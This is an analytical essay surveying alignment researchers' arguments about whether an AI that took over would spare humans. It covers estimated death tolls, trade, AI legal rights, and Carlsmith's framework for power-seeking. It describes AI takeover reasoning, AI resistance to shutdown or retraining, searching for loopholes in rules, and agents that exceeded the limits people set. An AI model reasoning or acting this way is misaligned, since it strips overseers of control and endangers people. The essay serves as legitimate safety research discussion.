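Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish between an AI that has all human values at a low weight and one that has only some of them. The first could give people a small world that was good in every respect. The second might give them a small world that was safe, healthy and entertaining but had no freedom in it, because the AI hadn't picked up freedom as a value. Giving the second AI more resources would make that world larger without making anyone freer.

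Even a desire for people to get what they want leaves a lot open. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine several ways an AI could act on it:

- It grants any wish within a small budget, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that.
- It satisfies people's wishes for revenge and cruelty as readily as their better ones.
- It governs people for ever by the values of the 2020s, however much they mature.
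- It lets people change but pushes them towards what it happens to like.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
- It moves everyone into a simulation, where the first people to master the controls become permanent dictators.

They describe these as illustrations and expect that an AI wouldn't care about people even this much. Their claim that few kinds of care lead to a good future, even if right, is partly a counting argument, so how much it matters depends on which kinds training favours. Christiano's point about asking people would also rule out several of the examples, since few would agree to let any one person's wish destroy everyone. His point helps less against an AI that slowly influences what people want, because they might approve at every stage.

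Some of these outcomes would satisfy a person who cared only about human survival, but hardly any would be coexistence, which requires that people run their own lives. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects, is almost as hard as solving alignment. His claim is more convincing for care that would leave people free than for care that would merely keep them alive.

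### Slight spite

If an AI has a trillion small desires, some of them could be unfriendly. One participant in the 2023 exchange asked Christiano why an AI that put a trillionth of its weight on kindness wouldn't also put a trillionth on watching its enemies suffer, or on having power over others. Both desires appear throughout human writing. The participant thought that, from a selfish point of view, being killed might be better than living under an AI with such a mixture of desires.

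Christiano agreed that an AI could have preferences about humans that conflict with what humans want. He had argued only that an AI was unlikely to be completely indifferent to humans, which isn't a reason to expect kindness rather than cruelty.

Training favours kindness to some extent, so spite seems less likely, but copies of GPT-4o turned malicious after training on bad advice, which shows that cruelty is possible. Even if kindness were ten times as likely as spite, people would lose on average if a spiteful AI harmed them more than ten times as much as a kind one helped them.

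An AI could also treat people terribly without any spite. Commenters pointed out that humans spend something on protecting animals but far more on eating them. One commenter hates factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't consider a future without chickens a loss. An AI that felt the same way about us might want the people who exist to be comfortable but see no reason for more people to be born.

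Greenblatt estimates about an 8% chance that an AI would cause mass deaths because it actively wanted to kill people or do something equally bad to them. He thinks AIs would probably, on reflection, want something less specific than a particular fate for the humans now alive. The same reasoning would count against a specific wish to keep those humans happy, but not against a general respect for whoever already exists. That may be why he and Christiano both put their hopes in such respect.

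### When slight care is too weak

An AI that cares slightly about people might also not spare them if doing so required a larger sacrifice. Greenblatt's notes describe an AI so impatient that a month's delay matters far more to it than losing a few distant galaxies. An AI might also care slightly but never act on it, just as people and organisations rarely act on tiny wishes that are easy to fulfil but unrelated to their main work.

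Competition could make sparing humans a much larger sacrifice. Suppose an AI with no rivals would lose a hundred-billionth of its resources by delaying for a month to spare people. An AI in a race might lose 1%, a billion times more, because its rivals would reach those resources first. In 2023, Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs that don't slow down for humans might also win more often and build successors like themselves, which would gradually remove slight care for humans from the AI population.

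People might also die during the takeover. An AI only somewhat stronger than humanity could find it easier to kill its opponents than to monitor them. Soares thinks even a very powerful AI would have a reason to kill them, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Christiano replied that a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from us with much less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, slight care would protect people least while the AI is still weak enough for them to threaten it.

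### Estimates of how many people would die

Several participants have given numerical estimates. Those below assume that AIs have already taken over against people's wishes, so they aren't predictions that people will die from AI.

| Estimate | Deaths after a takeover |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% chance that over 99% die, later lowered to about 20% |
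| Greenblatt, 2025 | About half of all people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate starts with an 85% chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and an 80% chance that a small motive is enough. Multiplying these gives roughly 70%. After allowing for AIs with stronger motives and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he reaches a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. Adding the risks from active hostility and the takeover itself raises the chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people killed across all cases is around half.

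He counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds without their informed consent until they are very different, or scans them into a computer in a way they would reject on reflection. His estimates therefore already include some of the edited humans that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. People disagree about such cases. One commenter thought an AI might reasonably decide that it knew better than we do what we would say about being scanned after thinking about it for a month.

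The discussion of the notes continued in 2026 in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. One response to Greenblatt predicts that a takeover would kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, with an average of about 89% of people dying. It argues that people would resist an AI that was boiling the oceans, so the AI would have to defeat them, and once hospitals, power and armies had failed, little would protect the survivors from extinction. The response compares this to plane crashes, which rarely kill about half the passengers.

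None of these numbers is based on measurement. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he doesn't think the difference between 25% and 90% of people dying should change what anyone does now. He and Christiano would regard an AI takeover as a disaster even if everyone lived, because people would lose control of almost everything.

The 85% also includes the chance that someone else would give the AI a reason to spare us, so it isn't just an estimate of how kind AIs will be. Greenblatt later said that perhaps 60% of his optimism came from such trades. He put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive at about 35%. If a small motive is enough 80% of the time, slight care alone would save most people from industrial expansion in only about 28% of takeovers. Another reader put the chance that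 training would make the AI care at 1%, reasoning that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way could probably also have prevented the takeover.

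## Whether humans and an AI could coexist without shared goals

An AI that didn't care about humans at all might still have reasons to leave them alone. Shared desires are neither necessary nor sufficient for peace. Two farmers who each want to own the same valley would describe their desire in the same words, and they fight over it. By the strict test they don't share the desire, because no outcome would satisfy both, but even a desire that passes the test can lead to conflict. The AI on the island loved the forest just as the people did, and it planted trees on their fields. A stamp collector and a deep-sea fisherman may care about different things and never come into conflict.

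Carlsmith imagines a society like ours with one extra group, people who like paperclips. They are kind and keep the law, and they spend most of their money on paperclips, which they stack in their backyards. Hardly anyone would see their taste as a problem. In Carlsmith's view, liberal societies require people to respect one another's boundaries and deal on fair terms, but not to want the same future.

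The example doesn't show that an AI would respect boundaries, because the neighbours in it are human and presumably want food, safety and friends as well as paperclips. Carlsmith suggests that in the future Yudkowsky fears, a boundary would hold only because of ethics or because someone had the power to defend it. An AI might keep the peace because it would gain less by fighting, or because it refuses to do certain things whatever it would gain.

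### How unrelated goals come to compete

The danger from an AI that is indifferent to humans depends on how much land and other resources it could use. People who build a highway over an anthill have nothing against the ants, but they need the same ground. Ants as a whole survive road-building because people want to pave only a small part of the land. If roads cover 1% of a region and the builders ignore ants completely, about 1% of the nests are destroyed, but no nests would be left if the builders had a use for every hectare.

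Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no rivals could find a use for almost any resource. With advanced technology, it could turn matter and energy into computers, backup systems or defences, which would help with nearly any goal. It could also start expanding with very few resources, since it would only have to build and launch one self-replicating space probe. Even an AI whose goals concerned only its home planet could use distant resources to plan better for that planet and protect it.

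A goal that sounds modest may not limit an AI. In Bostrom's example, an AI has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep recounting them in case it made a mistake. If each count removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the tenth count adds almost no certainty, but an AI with no better use for its resources would still carry it out.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and living things for energy. He says it would burn plants and animals if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. He guesses from memory that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning it would give the AI a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight, which would matter mostly to an AI in a hurry. Christiano called this a rounding error compared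 with the time an AI would lose by keeping the Earth livable.

None of this shows that an AI would take what it could use. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* draws on Dmitri Gallow's distinction between the claim that power would help an agent with most of the goals it might have and the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue whatever helps in this way. Most people could do more of what they want with an extra ten million dollars, but few rob banks to get it. Getting from the first claim to the second requires knowing what else the agent wants, what it risks, and what it could get peacefully.

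### What trade could offer

Two agents with unrelated goals can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Economists explain this by *comparative advantage*, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task. For example, if an AI and a person can each spend an hour writing programs or inspecting bridges, whichever one inspects bridges gives up the programs it could have written in that hour.

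| | Programs per hour | Bridges per hour | Programs given up per bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI offers the person two programs for each bridge she inspects. In an hour she inspects two bridges and receives four programs, when she could have written only one herself. The AI saves the six minutes it would have spent inspecting those bridges, writes ten programs in that time, and keeps six after giving her four.

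If the AI became a million times faster at both tasks, it would still gain six programs from an hour of her work, but those six would be a tiny share of its output and might not be worth the time it took to explain the job.

More seriously, the example ignores the food, land and energy the person needs to stay alive. Suppose the resources that keep her alive for an hour could instead run machines that write 50 programs. Her work saves the AI ten programs at most, so it would gain more by taking her resources than by trading with her.

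Someone whose work nobody wanted could still do well if her property were secure. If she owned ten times as much land as she needed, she could rent nine-tenths to an AI and live on the income. But the AI would pay rent only if taking the land were harder or riskier than paying. Comparative advantage can explain why an AI would trade with people rather than ignore them, but not why it would trade with them rather than rob them.

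Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them. Most remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. He says people still keep huge numbers of cows partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. An AI that could turn the matter in a human into a better trading partner would have no economic reason to keep the human.

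Christiano described a stranger kind of trade that needs no human labour. People might keep control of some advanced AIs and lose control of others. Those who kept control could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated humanity, and reward the AI if it spares the simulated humans. An AI that really had won couldn't rule out being in such a simulation. If it thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was in one, and expected a reward there of a hundred-thousandth of the universe, sparing people would be worth a hundred-millionth of the universe to it. That is ten times Christiano's highest guess at what it would gain by killing everyone.

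Soares finds such reasons for mercy relatively implausible but doesn't rule them out. Whether the AI shows mercy depends on its guess about who might be testing it and what they would reward. Bostrom similarly notes that an AI that suspected it was in a simulation could have all sorts of reasons to act differently.

### Contracts and the balance of power

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a change in the law that could make peace more attractive to both sides. They consider AIs that are at least as capable as humans, have somewhat different goals, and are powerful enough to be a threat. Under present law, the company that built such an AI would own it. If the AI's goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would prefer a replacement with an 80% overlap, so it would have a reason to turn the AI off or retrain it. Either would prevent the AI from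 achieving its goals, so the AI would have a reason to resist.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the humans' result first and the AI's second.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
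|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI does not attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

Some obvious legal remedies wouldn't help much. A threat of punishment has little effect on an AI that already expects people to shut it down. People could give AIs a right not to be shut down, but they couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. A treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other wouldn't be enough either, because the side that was destroyed couldn't enforce it.

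Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Courts can enforce small bargains. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each side gives up something it values less than what it receives, and over many years the gains could become enormous. An attack would end those gains. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this may be why countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war.

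Suppose trade adds 10 to each side's result if both keep the peace. Each then gets 13 from peace and only 5 from a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to attack first. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Even with the gains from trade, each side has to trust the other to keep the peace.

The result also depends on the balance of power. Suppose the AI's 5 for a surprise attack is the average of two equally likely outcomes, a win worth 20 and a loss worth −10. If its chance of winning rises above about 77%, attacking is worth more than the 13 it gets from peace and trade. If the AI needs people less, so that trade adds only 2, attacking is as good as peace even with a 50% chance of winning. As an AI becomes more capable, it could easily become both more likely to win and less dependent on people. A right to own property could add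 to both effects, since an AI that profits from trade can buy more computers.

Salib and Goldstein list many ways in which disastrous conflict could still happen even if AIs had rights. They argue that human work may keep its value for longer than people expect, because people may at first still be better at some tasks and may later keep a comparative advantage. But even if human work keeps some value, it might not be worth more than the resources a worker uses.

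Bostrom warned in 2012 about relying on this kind of cooperation. People might be able to arrange for an AI to calculate the most digits of pi by treating humans well, but it would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to calculate more by destroying them. Carlsmith also notes that the practical benefits of tolerance usually come when different groups have roughly similar power. He thinks humans and AIs may go through a period of similar power, and he would use it to give AIs a reason to join a fair project with humans. Trade could keep the peace during that period, but what happened afterwards would depend on what the AIs wanted by then.

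### Four factors in the choice to seize power

Carlsmith has a more general way to work out whether an AI would try to take power. It applies to AIs that make plans and carry them out, and that care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. (An AI with ten minutes to finish some code has little time to steal computers and make use of them.) Such an AI compares its best peaceful option with its best "rogue" option, which means gaining or keeping power in a way that people didn't intend. Four features of its motives affect the choice:

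- *Satisfaction*: how good the peaceful option is for the AI.
- *Inhibition*: how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed.
- *Failure aversion*: how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.
- *Ambition*: how much it values the power it would gain.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She would have a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to leave the country and live under a false name. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and pay. Her inhibition is her reluctance to lie and steal, and her failure aversion is mostly fear of the police. Her ambition is how much she wants the $10 million, given that she would have to live as a fugitive.

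As a rough formula, she steals if

$$p(A-I)-(1-p)F>S,$$

where *p* is her chance of success and the other letters stand for ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction. Suppose *A* is 100, *I* is 30, *F* is 60 and *S* is 20. The table shows what would change her mind.

| Situation | Value of stealing | Value of her job | Does she steal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success | 5 | 20 | No |
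| 95% chance of success | 63.5 | 20 | Yes |
| 95% chance, and *I* rises to 80 | 16 | 20 | No |
| 95% chance, and she likes her job more (*S* = 70) | 63.5 | 70 | No |

Carlsmith thinks writers on AI have paid too much attention to two extremes: AIs that people could trust with any amount of power, and safeguards that would work however bad an AI's motives were. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Developers could likewise restrict what an AI can do and shape its motives, without doing either perfectly.

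The usual argument for expecting a takeover leaves out most of these factors. It assumes that the AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Failure aversion then hardly matters, because the AI won't fail. Inhibition also matters much less, because the AI can probably find a method it doesn't mind using. The AI would take over if it even slightly preferred having power to the best peaceful option. Carlsmith points out that, by this reasoning, even an AI with perfect long-term goals would take over, since it could expect to do more good than people who keep quarrelling and making mistakes.

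In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one participant objected that a violent takeover would be costly and could fail, and that no single AI would control everything. Another replied that the argument already accounts for this, because it applies only to an AI that could take over very easily. Both can be right, since the argument is strong for an AI in that position but has little bearing on earlier AIs, for which all four factors matter.

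### How an AI might see a future run by humans

People usually cite value fragility to explain why humans would hate an AI's preferred future, but an AI could object to humans' preferred future for the same reason. A paperclip AI would value a galaxy of happy people no more than a person would value a galaxy of paperclips. If values are fragile, even an AI with nearly human values could find little to like in a future that humans had shaped with advanced technology.

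This would lower its satisfaction with peace, so it would accept a riskier attempt to take power. Suppose its ambition is 100, its failure aversion is 60, and it has no inhibitions. If a future run by humans is worth 90 to it, it will attack only if its chance of success is above about 94%. If that future is worth 5, a chance of 41% is enough. (Fragility makes less difference when takeover is certain and easy, since the AI would then attack even to gain the last few points.)

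Several things could make such an AI more satisfied with peace. Humans might credibly promise it a share of the future, which could be enough for an AI that needs few resources to get most of what it wants. It might care mainly about the next few days, in which case what humans did with other galaxies centuries later would hardly matter to it. It might also be less ambitious if it couldn't take over alone. For example, if it needed help from 99 other AIs with different goals, it might get only a hundredth of what they won together.

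### Refusing to do certain things

An employee with access to her company's payment system could refuse to steal from it even if she didn't care whether the company succeeded. Carlsmith argues that AI safety depends mainly on this sort of refusal. An AI would have to reject every opportunity to seize power that it actually had, but it wouldn't have to want the same long-term future as humans.

He contrasts two kinds of AI that Yudkowsky has described. A *sovereign* AI would have goals so exactly right that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it. A *corrigible* AI follows instructions and accepts correction or shutdown, even though its goals are imperfect. Since Carlsmith wouldn't trust today's methods to produce a sovereign AI, he wants developers to aim for something like corrigibility. (He also doubts that it would be ideal for even a perfectly kind AI to rule over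 us.)

A rule about actions differs from a goal about outcomes. An AI that wanted there to be as few lies as possible might tell one now to prevent five others. An AI with a rule against lying wouldn't, even if it foresaw that honesty now would lead it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI with a rule of following instructions would let people shut it down, even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterward. If it instead wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over time, it would have a reason to resist.

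Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents won't behave like this, because an agent whose choices don't fit one consistent utility function can lose out. For example, someone whose preferences form a cycle will pay a little for each exchange and end up back where they started, with less money. Carlsmith answers that an AI with a rule against lying need not have circular preferences at any one time. He also doubts that such losses would matter much in practice, because people who want to succeed usually gain more from charm and energy than from making their preferences perfectly consistent.

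### Honesty and "schmonesty"

An AI could still be safe even if developers fail to give it exactly the rule they intended. Carlsmith imagines two AIs that differ only in that one cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a concept that leads to the same behaviour as honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Suppose the first AI is safe because it won't lie to gain power. The second will be just as safe if schmonesty also forbids the lies it would need to tell to gain power.

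People's ideas of honesty differ in the same way. Bob and Sally might agree about every ordinary case and disagree about some bizarre ones. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, their disagreement makes you a little less sure about Bob, but it gives you no reason to expect him to lie.

Carlsmith thinks an agent can follow a slightly wrong rule more safely than it can maximise a slightly wrong goal. The difference is like that between recognising a face and searching for the most facelike image possible. Most honest people treat honesty as a rule. They reject lies and then choose what to say for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest thing they could say.

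An AI with a slightly wrong idea of honesty, which looked for the most "schmonest" action available, might do something peculiar, but it wouldn't obviously need to take over the world. More power is nearly always useful for bringing about a particular distant future, but often isn't for someone who wants only to do a certain kind of thing now. Carlsmith has seen arguments that values are fragile, but no comparable argument that a small error in an AI's rules would probably lead it to seize power, though he says he is open to one.

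### Routes that the rules don't cover

A rule that works in most cases may still fail when a capable planner looks for a way around it. Suppose an AI follows "schmonesty", a rule that forbids 99.9% of the lies that honesty forbids, and the lies it allows are scattered at random. If the AI thought of a single dishonest plan, there would be a 0.1% chance that the rule allowed it. If it considered 1,000 different dishonest plans, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that the rule allowed. With 10,000 plans, it would almost certainly find one.

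If developers block one harmful route to a goal, a strong optimiser takes the closest route they left open. Researchers call this the problem of the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. Forbidding more actions may just lead the AI to a harmful one that nobody thought to forbid. This can happen even if the AI's concepts are familiar to humans, since an AI that followed human moral rules exactly might find a way to take over the world that broke none of them.

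Carlsmith regards this as one of the two biggest problems for corrigible AI. His main reply is that its seriousness depends heavily on how many routes are open to the AI. In the example above, an AI that could find only ten dishonest plans would have about a 1% chance of finding one that schmonesty allowed. Developers can close many routes by limiting an AI's access and monitoring what it does, so its rules need to cover only the rest. He also thinks people can identify many of the most important kinds of rogue behaviour in advance. They could give an AI specific prohibitions and a general instruction to behave corrigibly, and have other instruction-following AIs look for gaps.

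He has another reply for AIs that pursue long-term goals only because someone has told them to. An AI that wants profits for their own sake and treats honesty as an obstacle could exploit any gap in its idea of honesty. But if an AI pursued profits only because its instructions said so, and it slightly misunderstood what following instructions meant, it might also pursue profits less effectively. That would make it less useful, but people could deal with this more easily than with an attempt to take over.

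The other big problem is how much weight to give a rule. Suppose an AI values a takeover at 1,000 and an ordinary helpful answer at 10. If it values each lie at -100, it will lie to take over. If it values each lie at -1,000,000, a one-in-1,000 chance that an answer counts as a lie lowers that answer's expected value by 1,000, so it will refuse to answer. Carlsmith thinks developers should avoid absolute prohibitions and look for a weight between these extremes. That could be difficult if the AI's opportunities became much more valuable after developers had chosen the weight.

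A rule could also stop working when an AI learned more. If the AI's idea of a lie depended on a picture of the world that it later gave up, it might no longer be clear what a rule against lying applied to. Carlsmith takes seriously the broader worry that very intelligent minds may tend to want to do things their own way, so people who wanted obedient AIs would always be working against that tendency.

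Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about an AI that gains far more options than it had in training also applies to rules. Carlsmith replies that developers could deny an AI any chance to go rogue while they make it more capable, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. But companies in a race may not have the time or self-control this would take.

The attack on Hugging Face counts against part of Carlsmith's case. In 2025, he hoped that future AIs would follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of the time, and thought this might be enough for people to get a great deal of safe work out of them. Within a year, OpenAI's agents had put their score ahead of the limits people set. Carlsmith can answer that he asks for AIs that refuse dependably, which these agents didn't do, but that makes it more urgent to find out how to train AIs that will.

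He never claimed the problem was easy. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down chances to seize power when they are more intelligent than humans and have strange motives. If people have to rely on such AIs at first, he wants people to use them to find a safer approach as quickly as possible.

### Losing ground peacefully

An AI that never attacked anyone could still leave humans with very little of the universe. Carlsmith extends his story about the people who like paperclips by supposing they are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else. They harm nobody, and their work makes other people richer and healthier. Within a few decades they are more powerful than all other groups combined, and they will eventually turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips. Everyone else keeps a secure and very generous piece of the universe to use as they like.

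This would be coexistence, since people would survive and run their own lives, but Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste of what the future could have been. He still considers it very different from a massacre, and more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded. Someone who cares mostly about living people might accept this outcome, but someone who cares mostly about what happens in distant galaxies might think it almost as bad as extinction.

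Humans might not keep a large share of wealth. Suppose humans begin with 90% of all wealth and AIs with 10%, and human wealth grows by 2% a year while AI wealth grows by 10%. After 50 years, humans are about 2.7 times as rich as before, but their share has fallen to about 17%. They can still live well if food and energy cost the same. But if AIs compete for the same land and energy, prices could rise faster than human incomes, and people could become unable to afford what they need to live, even if no one steals from them.

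Carlsmith acknowledges that a world could obey basic liberal rules and still turn out bleak, for example if everyone lost their property through legal competition. The participant who doubted that AIs would take over by force conceded that the objection didn't cover a lawful takeover, in which people gradually hand over control. An AI that refuses to kill, steal or deceive would protect people from the worst kinds of conflict. People might also need guaranteed rights to enough land and energy to live on, and AIs would have to respect those rights even when they could buy the resources.
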